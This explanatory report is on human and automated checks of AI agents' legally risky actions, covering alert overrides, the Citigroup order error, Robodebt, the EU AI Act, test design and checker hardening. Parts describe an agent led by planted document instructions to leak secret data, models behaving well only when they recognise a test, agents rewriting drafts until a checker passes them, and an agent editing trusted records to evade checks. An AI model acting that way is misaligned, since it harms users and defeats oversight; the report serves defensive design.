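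Even careful people can have a high override rate. At the bank, where 16% of flags are true, an employee who never made a mistake would override 84% of them. The more important measure is how often people override flags they should have followed. The share of alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, and the review's abstract gives no pooled figure. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to the patients.

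HealthExec's *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients* describes a study by Karen Nanji and colleagues of three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors there overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate. But that share varied widely by type of alert, and was only 2.2% for alerts about patients' kidney function. A hospital that treated all overrides alike would therefore have missed its most dangerous category.

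Doctors are right to override many of the alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a system that raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders in less than a year. The researchers reviewed 382 of the alerts against patients' records and judged 28 of them (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher across the whole system.

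According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alarms can make clinicians override alerts automatically and overlook the true ones. If the bank's staff did the same and overrode 79.8% of flags regardless of content, they would override about 76 of the 95 true flags. The bank would then stop only 19% of conflicts, even though the checker caught 95% of them.

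Asking for a reason doesn't necessarily help. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding an alert, such as "Will monitor", did little to explain the decision. A bank that requires justifications would need someone to read them and perhaps send back any that could apply to every case.

Drug alerts do some good despite the overrides. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US evidence review, found moderately strong evidence that prescribing systems with alerts reduce medication errors, and that improved or better-targeted systems reduce them further. Common improvements include removing less serious interactions from the database and using the patient's laboratory results to decide whether to raise an alert. A checker at the bank could similarly look up the closing date before flagging a deletion, instead of flagging every deletion that involves a passport.

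### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The notice documents unusually well how a person and a set of software checks dealt with the same bad instruction, although the instruction came from a typing error rather than an unlawful AI recommendation.

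The first check failed by coincidence. The trader looked at one field to confirm the basket's value, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override. One soft block was meant to warn about the size of the whole basket, but instead it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader could either override the soft blocks or cancel everything, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

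The hard blocks stopped 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion, and let the other 291 continue. A final window displayed their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Further controls stopped or suspended most of these orders, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

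The length of the list clearly mattered, and both regulators criticised the pop-up. But a shorter list might not have been enough, since the trader also clicked past a window with one clear and absurd number. The trader discovered the mistake when a different system showed a falling position of −$800 million, where the trader had expected exposure to rise by more than $1 billion. This suggests that people notice a mismatch with a figure they have in mind more readily than they notice a routine request to confirm. So if an employee mistyped an instruction, the bank's flag could display "You asked to delete 1 customer's marketing data. This will delete 413 protected records."

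The hard blocks had a separate flaw because they tested each order on its own. Citigroup's New York desk had used a block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup added one with a $4 billion limit 11 days after the incident. When a hard block stops part of a recommendation, it is safer to hold the whole recommendation until somebody has reviewed all of it.

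Other people received alerts too. A team covering for colleagues on leave did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders, although some of its members were trying to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team emailed the first team about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later. A bank that escalates flags therefore needs to decide who covers for an absent colleague, and what happens to the action if nobody replies.

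### Robodebt and the advice that stopped nothing

Citigroup's trader didn't want to sell $444 billion of shares, and would have cancelled the order if they had understood the warnings. People who want to go ahead are harder to stop. Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated programme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, began even though government lawyers had already advised against its central method.

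The method, income averaging, spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six, averaging treated them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had earned nothing. The scheme could then demand repayment of benefits they had been entitled to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

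The Department of Human Services developed the scheme and set out its main features in June 2014, in a minute that did not mention legislation as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services learned of the plan that October and asked for legal advice. According to LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, the advice in November was that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation".

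The scheme began the following year anyway. At the hearings, commissioner Catherine Holmes observed that Social Services had not given its advice to Human Services, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. A checker can likewise miss a legal conflict if it is asked the wrong question. If the bank had asked only whether the assistant's letters were polite and accurate, the answer would not have revealed the unlawful deletions.

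The advice was also poor. According to Lawyers Weekly, the commissioner found that the departments' in-house lawyers rarely referred to legislation or court decisions and took a "remarkably passive approach". Officials have little to check an opinion against when it has no citations, and ministers and officials later relied on one such opinion to justify the scheme.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that Human Services dropped a A$40,000 debt after a Melbourne woman, Madeleine Masterton, challenged it in court, which avoided a hearing that would have ruled on averaging. The scheme continued for months after the department received further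 legal advice that it was probably unlawful. The inquiry's report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", which the government quoted in the foreword to its response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Better wording of the 2014 advice would probably not have changed this outcome, because the people running the scheme never received the advice. An organisation can reduce that risk by sending serious flags to someone outside the team that wants the action and requiring a recorded answer before the action goes ahead. These measures would not guarantee a lawful decision, but each would make it harder for officials to claim later that nobody had told them.

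### Refusing or leaving the decision to a person

As a stronger remedy, *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers build agents that refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. The law would place duties directly on the agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent that reliably does what its user intends is only as law-abiding as the user. They call agents that obey regardless of the law "AI henchmen". Lawsuits and prosecutions can deter some users but work less well against governments. As the Lawfare proceedings explain, officials often have immunity, public funds pay for most settlements, and a president can pardon crimes. Human officials may still refuse an unlawful order because they fear prison or disgrace, or think it is wrong. An AI agent has none of these reasons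 by default, so replacing officials with agents could remove a check that the law has always relied on. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the case strongest for agents that exercise government power, and are unsure when the law should require such designs elsewhere.

Robodebt partly supports this argument. An agent that refused to calculate debts by averaging could not have left the advice in another department's files. But the agent would first have had to recognise that averaging was unlawful, and the department running the scheme never asked its own lawyers whether it was.

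Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal part of the proposal workable. Spanish investment funds, for example, are not legal persons, but they have their own tax numbers and assets, and the authorities can fine them directly. An AI agent could similarly have money set aside to pay fines. She is more doubtful about the technical part. Developers can't yet guarantee that a model will follow any constraint, legal or ethical. Some models have behaved well when they recognised a test and differently otherwise, so an agent might pass an evaluation of its lawfulness and then break the law in use, which she calls "performative compliance". An agent might also satisfy the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and teaching it to recognise the purpose brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

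Refusals can also be wrong. If the agent in the earlier calculation refused every recommendation that the checker flagged, it would refuse 495 lawful ones to stop 95 unlawful ones. The workshop's participants suggested that an agent could also learn to refuse certain requests from men more often than from women, because men commit more violent crime. Those refusals would themselves break discrimination law. Some scholars also object to enforcing every rule strictly, even when the verdict is right.

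An informed person can do several things that a refusing agent can't. The bank's employee may know that the closing date is wrong, or she can telephone the customer. When the law is unsettled, as it is for New York's housing vouchers, a person can get advice and accept the risk of acting on one reading, and a court can later ask them for their reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues partly agree. They think an agent should consult human lawyers in some situations, but that doing so for every legal question would make it much less useful.

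The argument for letting a person decide is weaker when that person has no time to read the flag or benefits from ignoring it. The bank could sensibly let the software block the deletion of protected records and let the employee decide about everything she can later undo. If she thinks a block is mistaken, she can ask a compliance officer to correct the closing date or the coded rule. That fixes the error for later cases too, which a button to skip the rule once would not do.

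### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those for judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and granting or reclaiming essential public benefits. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates.

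The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means.

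Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

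The bank's letters assistant is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, because answering erasure requests is not a listed use. An automated scheme to reclaim benefits is on the list, but the Act's recitals exclude software that only applies rules written by people. The Act might therefore not cover a simple averaging formula like Robodebt's, even though it would cover a more sophisticated system for the same purpose.

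These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on July 27. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

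Article 14 does not limit how many flags one person may have to review, or set a minimum share that must be correct. After the duties take effect, regulators and courts will have to decide whether a person who receives 590 flags, 495 of them false alarms, can oversee a system effectively.

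## Testing and hardening a checker

The estimate of 590 flags assumed certain rates of caught conflicts and false alarms. To measure those rates, the bank needs a test set of recommendations whose correct verdicts it already knows.

### Real and constructed cases

The bank's own past recommendations make the most realistic test. But if only 1% of them conflict with the law, lawyers would have to review about 30,000 to find 300 conflicts, so most test sets also include constructed cases.

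In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) constructed all 120 cases because companies publish almost no documentation on how their high-risk AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act. The researchers used a language model to invent systems for uses such as credit scoring, plan whether and how each would breach a particular article, and write a matching excerpt of technical documentation. Legal experts gave the excerpts a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5.

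Constructed cases may still be too easy, since a model told to include a breach may describe it more plainly than a real company would. The bank should report its results on real and constructed cases separately. It also can't use a test set that is half conflicts to estimate what share of flags will be correct, since conflicts are much rarer in practice.

### Near-miss pairs

A checker can do well on a test set by reacting to the general subject of a case. Near-miss pairs make this harder, because the two cases in each pair differ in one legally decisive fact and so need different verdicts. The test set should also include cases changed in ways that make no legal difference. The bank could start with a recommendation to delete a passport copy two years after the customer left, then vary it.

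| Change to the case | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Conflict |
| The customer left six years ago | No conflict |
| The customer left five years ago tomorrow | Conflict |
| The closing date is missing | Undetermined |
| The customer's letter is angry and threatens to go to the newspapers | Conflict |
| The letter gives the same facts in a different order | Conflict |

The case one day short of five years would expose the coder's 1,826-day rule, which sometimes allows deletion a day early.

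In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 short criminal cases to include some changes that should alter which statutes apply, such as making an intentional act negligent, and others that should not, such as changing the defendant's wealth. They compared GPT-5.2 alone with LexGuard, their own system, in which GPT-5.2 extracts the facts and a solver tests them against formalized statutes. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 alone scored 0.74 for changing its answer when it should, and LexGuard scored 0.84. Because a changed answer can still be wrong, they also scored whether the new statutes were correct, and GPT-5.2 alone scored 0.69 and LexGuard 0.77.

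### When lawyers disagree

Three legal experts from a panel of six scored each excerpt in AIReg-Bench from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient. Leaving both out would have raised the figure to 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept every score to avoid choosing experts after seeing the results.

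The test uses the median of the three experts' scores as the correct answer. In the most disputed case, about risk management for a credit-scoring system, the scores were 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so the system counts as clearly compliant, although one expert was confident that it was not. A checker that returned "undetermined" would lose marks, even though that may be the best answer.

Agreement among human labellers can be even lower on hard cases. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark for checking whether company reports follow international accounting standards. Analysts labelled only the items on which three language models had disagreed. When three analysts labelled the same 161 items, all three agreed on 81, two agreed on 75, and each gave a different answer on five. The benchmark uses the majority label where two agreed.

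Taking a majority is reasonable if the third person overlooked something, but it hides the disagreement if the law is unsettled. The bank's lawyers should therefore write down their reasons and discuss the cases on which they differ. If they disagree because a fact is missing or a point of law is unsettled, the correct label is "undetermined". *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, goes further by prioritizing sound analysis over collecting several labels for each question. Seventeen senior annotators led its validation.

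A checker can also agree well with the experts on average and still be lenient. In AIReg-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of 120 excerpts. But o3 mini scored 54.2% of excerpts as more compliant than the experts did, and 1.7% as less compliant. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency but worsened its results on the other three measures. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the bank would need to repeat the test with its own models.

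### What a test without misses can support

Suppose the checker catches all 300 known conflicts in the bank's test set. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses each conflict with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none of *n* conflicts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
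p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

If a checker catches all 300 conflicts in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is just under 1%. A checker that misses 1% or more of conflicts would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 300.

| Known conflicts in the test | Conflicts missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 75 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
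| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% |

The first row applies to ComplianceAgent, the Canadian system that classified all ten unlawful texts correctly. A system that misses a quarter of violations could still get that perfect score. The second row applies if the bank divides its 300 conflicts equally among forbidden acts, omitted duties, missing preconditions and linked acts, which leaves only 75 of each. If the checker misses even one conflict, the bank would need 473 conflicts to support a miss rate below 1%.

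The bound holds only for conflicts like those in the test. If all 300 concern identity documents, it doesn't apply to marketing consent. The cases also have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of ten letters are closer to ten cases than to 300. If the bank finds misses and fixes the checker, it needs new cases to get a new bound, because a clean result on the same test mainly confirms the fixes.

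### Choosing when to abstain

A checker can avoid some errors by returning "undetermined" when its confidence is low, but this reduces its coverage, the share of cases in which it gives a definite verdict. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory of this tradeoff to a 1970 paper by Chow, who weighed the loss from an error against the loss from declining to answer. If a wrong verdict costs the bank 50 times as much as a review by an employee, the checker should return "undetermined" whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 2%.

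That rule works only if the checker's confidence is calibrated, as *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) points out in a study of legal judgments. When a calibrated checker reports 98% confidence, it is right 98% of the time. If a checker reports 98% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, a 2% threshold lets through five times as many errors as the bank intended.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set the threshold from a judge's results on cases with known answers instead of trusting its reported confidence. They sort the judge's verdicts by uncertainty and choose the loosest threshold at which the upper bound on the error rate stays below a preset limit. The bound generalizes the calculation above to allow for some errors. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains only if it is still too uncertain.

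The researchers tested this on factual questions, using language models to judge whether another model's answers were correct. The table shows the coverage of one judge, Qwen3-14B, on an easy set of questions (TriviaQA) and a harder one (HotpotQA).

| Permitted error rate | Coverage, easier questions | Coverage, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
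| 20% | 100% | 86% |

Average error rates stayed within the limit in every configuration, but with a 5% limit the judge hardly ever answered the harder questions. Searching sometimes helped a lot. On another question set, with a 20% limit, it raised a smaller judge's coverage from 7% to 82%. The bank's checker could similarly look up a missing closing date before passing a case to an employee.

The bank needs a separate limit on the share of known conflicts that the checker approves, because a limit on the overall error rate would not protect it. Only 1% of the bank's recommendations conflict with the law, so a checker that approved everything would be wrong 1% of the time. The bank should also review a sample of abstentions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes correct abstentions, where the system would otherwise have been wrong, from "lost value", where it would have been right.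 If most abstentions are lost value, the threshold is probably too strict.

### False claims and hidden instructions

Tests on ordinary cases don't show how a checker will respond to people who want a particular verdict. Suppose the former customer claims in her letter that she closed her account six years ago. If the checker accepts that date, it will approve deleting records that the bank must keep for three more years.

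The defence, as in LeanGuard, is to accept decisive facts only from trusted records, such as the accounts database for closing dates. Similarly, Palumbo and colleagues' monitor uses validated credentials, rather than the text of a message, to identify who is making a request. LexGuard links each fact to the passage that supports it. This helps to catch facts that a model has invented, but the passage itself may be false. If no trusted record exists, the checker should store the statement as a claim and return "undetermined" when the verdict depends on it.

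Documents can also contain text that a language model treats as an instruction. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with an agent that summarised documents and emailed the summaries. One document contained instructions to send secret data to an outsider. The agent leaked the data in all five trials when the only protection was a prompt telling it not to. With the monitor, there were no leaks in five trials of each configuration. Five trials alone would leave an upper bound of 45% on the attack's success rate, but the monitor's rules forbid such emails whatever the agent has read, which is stronger evidence.

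A checker that uses a language model needs the same separation. The bank should store the rules where no letter or attachment can alter them, and ask the model questions that it can answer only with a date, yes or no. An instruction planted in a letter or attachment could then corrupt one answer but could not change the retention period.

Chen and colleagues added misleading material to cases, such as irrelevant expert opinions and references to statutes that did not apply. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-5.2 alone and 50% of the time against LexGuard. LexGuard's solver works from fixed rules, but language models still choose the candidate statutes and extract the facts, so misleading text can affect what the solver receives.

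### Rewording

A change of wording can alter a verdict even when nobody is trying to deceive the checker. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) gave four small language models 49 cases, asked four yes-or-no questions about each, and varied the order of the questions. On data privacy, phi4-mini agreed with the expected answers 77.5% of the time in the original order and 52.5% in another. There were only about ten cases per subject, so chance could explain some of the drop, but the bank can easily run the same test on its own model.

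Another model, mistral:7b, was equally accurate in every order, but was right only 51.5% of the time. The bank should therefore test both whether rewording changes a verdict and whether the verdict is correct. For each important case, it could include several versions that vary the order, tone and vocabulary, and count the case as passed only if the checker gets them all right. For a model judge, it should add versions with an edited rule, as in the earlier test that deleted or negated rules.

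### Systems that learn to pass

An AI system can find a checker's gaps even when nobody is attacking the checker. Suppose the bank's assistant rewrites a rejected recommendation until the checker approves it. If every draft is unlawful and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten drafts passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Training the assistant on the checker's verdicts could have a similar effect, because it would reward unlawful drafts that the checker approves by mistake.

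Public tests have the same weakness. *LexFlip* (2026) tests whether software detects one-word edits that change a text's legal meaning, such as replacing the French *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). It warns that developers could tune a system to detect such edits without making it more sensitive to legal meaning in general.

The bank can allow two or three rewrites before sending the case to a person. It can also withhold the results of some checks from both the assistant and its developers. If the pass rate rises on the other checks but not on the withheld ones, the assistant is probably learning to satisfy the checker rather than follow the law.

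People should also audit a random sample of approved recommendations. In the earlier example, the checker passed five conflicts among about 9,400 approvals, or 0.05%. To support a rate that low, an audit would have to check nearly 6,000 approvals and find no conflicts. The bank can use its lawyers' time better by sampling more of the approvals where a missed conflict would do the most harm, such as deletions, and more of those that took the assistant several attempts.

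### When the law changes

A checker that passed every test last year can be wrong today because the law has changed. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on Korean law, distinguishes four causes of changed judgments: amended texts, reinterpretation by the courts, shifts in underlying norms, and changed factual or economic conditions. Comparing versions of the text reveals only amendments, so somebody also has to follow court decisions and official guidance and decide whether a coded rule still holds.

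Every rule should have a start date and, if it expires, an end date. For example, a bank can code the retention rule in the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation now, then test one deletion dated July 9, 2027, the day before the regulation applies, and another dated July 10. Start dates can change, as they did for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. A checker that still used the original date would now report breaches of duties that don't yet apply.

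After any change to the rules, the bank should rerun its old test cases to check that the change hasn't broken something that used to work. Programmers call these regression tests. LexGuard similarly accepts a formalized statute only after testing whether known cases trigger the expected provisions. If the bank's country extended the retention period from five years to ten, the lawyers would first list the verdicts that should change. Deleting a passport copy after seven years should become a conflict, while deletions after two or 12 years should keep their old verdicts. Any other change in the results needs an explanation. The bank should also rerun the tests when a supplier updates the language model, even if the law hasn't changed.

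The bank then has to recheck open cases. It may have scheduled a deletion for next month because of a "no conflict" verdict under the old rule. If each stored verdict lists the version of every rule used to reach it, software can find the affected cases and suspend them. A lawyer must also determine whether the longer period covers customers who left before the change, since new laws often have special provisions for existing cases.

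### Two checkers instead of one

Adding a second checker seems an obvious way to catch more conflicts. If two checkers each miss 10% and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If they fail on the same cases, both miss 10% and the second adds nothing. For two checkers with the same miss rate *m* and an error correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

```
m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)
```

Measured correlations between language models' errors are often high. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation was only 0.07 when the researchers paired leading models with smaller open-weights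 models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task is fairly close to a compliance check, although the correct answers came from a vote of 100 people and some were debatable. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. Better ways of combining the models' votes barely helped.

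The table applies these correlations to two checkers that each miss 10% of conflicts. None of the correlations comes from legal conflicts, so the results are only a guide.

| Error correlation | Source | Conflicts missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 1.0% |
| 0.07 | Leading and open-weights models, Hossain and colleagues | 1.6% |
| 0.39 | Nine models, Kohli | 4.5% |
| 0.56 | Three leading models, Hossain and colleagues | 6.0% |
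| 1 | Identical errors | 10.0% |

Models bought from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people.

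Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that a model acting as a judge overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. The bank should therefore avoid using the same model, or a closely related one, both to write its recommendations and to check them.

It is better to combine checkers that work differently. A date calculation in code and a language model's reading of the letter are unlikely to fail for the same reason, unless both depend on the same wrong closing date or the same failed search for rules. The bank can count how many of its 300 known conflicts both checkers miss. If each misses 30, they would share about three misses if their misses were independent and about 18 if the correlation between them were 0.56.

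Dussert proposes sending cases to a person when judges disagree. This is a sensible use of a second checker, but it can't catch errors that both make. Stopping an action when either checker objects reduces misses further but causes more false alarms. If each checker has a 5% false-alarm rate and the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 9.75%.

### Fail-closed design and its cost

When a checker crashes, times out or loses its connection to a database, a fail-closed design delays the deletion. By contrast, if one component of Dussert's software can't reach the store that holds its compliance settings, the chatbot continues without the instruction describing its compliance framework. That may be acceptable for a reminder in a prompt, but it would be dangerous for the block on deleting identity documents.

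A checker that refuses by default will block some lawful actions. If a check needs five facts and each is independently available 99% of the time, the checker will refuse about 5% of lawful actions for lack of information. LeanGuard's read-only setup was an extreme case that stopped most legitimate tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues measured a smaller drop in task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read. Their monitor reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 83.7%. With a broader restriction on information flow, security was similar but agents completed only 33.2% of the tasks, so more precise rules can recover much of the loss. The monitor improved results on customer-service tasks. Average success in the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, perhaps because the monitor's feedback helped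 agents correct their mistakes.

Refusing every deletion would also break the duty to erase the marketing preferences, so each refusal needs an owner and a deadline. The bank can also refuse only the actions that depend on the missing fact.

### Who can change the rules

None of these defences helps if the agent can edit the rules. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any policy that lets an agent change the policy or the software that enforces it. At the bank, the agent's account should not have permission to change the rules, the trusted records, the logs or the checker's settings. Otherwise, the agent could change the closing date in the records so that a forbidden deletion appears lawful to the checker.

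The people who change the checker's rules need limits too. For example, a lawyer can approve the meaning of a new rule and an engineer can install it, with neither able to do both. Before installation, software can check for contradictions between permissions and prohibitions and run the regression tests. A team with a daily quota of erasure requests to close should not control the rules that slow it down.

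Somebody must still be able to switch the checker off if it starts blocking everything. Switching it off should also stop the agent from deleting records, so that the work passes to employees instead of continuing unchecked. If the bank needs an exception for an urgent case, a compliance officer can approve only that action, with a recorded reason and an expiry time.

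## Where checking fails in open-ended situations

The bank's checker can fail even if nobody has tampered with it, its coded rules match the statutes, and its records are accurate. This is because the law contains words whose limits nobody has settled, and people and agents do things the checker's designers never considered.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car, so whoever applies the rule has to make a choice. Hart later called this property of legal language open texture.

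Tighter wording helps less than one might expect. If the council changes "vehicles" to "motor vehicles", the rule allows ordinary bicycles, but it is unclear whether it allows electric ones. An ambulance, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives as a hard case, raises a different problem. It is a motor vehicle by any definition, but few people would want the rule to keep it from reaching someone having a heart attack.

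Legislators sometimes choose vague words on purpose. Vague wording helps lawmakers with different aims agree on a text, and leaves room for circumstances nobody can predict (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*). Terms such as "reasonable" and "necessary" are standards, so applying them takes judgment, unlike a speed limit, which can be checked by measurement alone.

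The bank faces this problem under Article 17, which lets it keep data necessary to defend against legal claims. Suppose the former customer once complained about a fee. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether her emails about it are necessary to defend against a claim that she hasn't brought and may never bring.

Most cases are easier than this, so a checker could decide the easy ones and return "undetermined" for the rest. But code alone can't tell which cases are easy. Whoever coded "vehicle" had to pick a definition, so the code classifies every bicycle as either a vehicle or not, even when the law is unclear. A language model can at least interpret the word in context.

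### How models interpret ordinary words

US judges often interpret a legal text by asking how ordinary speakers would understand it. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about a contractor's insurance. He reasoned that language models learn from so much everyday text that they can predict how people use words.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on 15 models with 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a driver's policy covers damage to "car accessories", and an accident breaks the navigation device in his car. The researchers asked each model in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. Some changes in wording were tiny, such as "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?". Others added a negation or asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

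Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when the question ended "yes or no?". Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer under all nine phrasings. GPT-4, the most stable model, accounted for five of these. It gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine phrasings in 68 disputes (49%). Some of the phrasings contained double negatives that confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome phrasings, only 33% of the results were unanimous.

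The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute, and GPT-4 came closest to these answers. When the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for GPT-4's probabilities, it matched the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's probabilities strongly favoured coverage.

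These models are old, and the researchers deliberately chose mostly models with little training after the initial stage on large amounts of text. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in phrasing but still matched people's judgments poorly. Newer models may therefore be more consistent without being much closer to ordinary usage.

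Models can also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked identical questions from a set of 500 based on real cases. Even with randomness set to zero, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes said one party should win and sometimes the other.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that answers converge across model families, settings and prompts, and that people disagree with each other much more than models do. It also compares three models from 2025 with human respondents in another researcher's data. The models' answers were 20 to 24 percentage points from the average human answer, while a typical individual's were 21 to 23 points away. Consulting one of these models was therefore about as informative as consulting one randomly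 chosen person, and much less informative than a survey.

### When models agree and the law is open

Consistent answers can still mislead. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the legally reasonable amount in 25 situations. They also surveyed 500 people, asking about half for the legally reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers to the same questions, but some of the medians were far apart.

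| Situation | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

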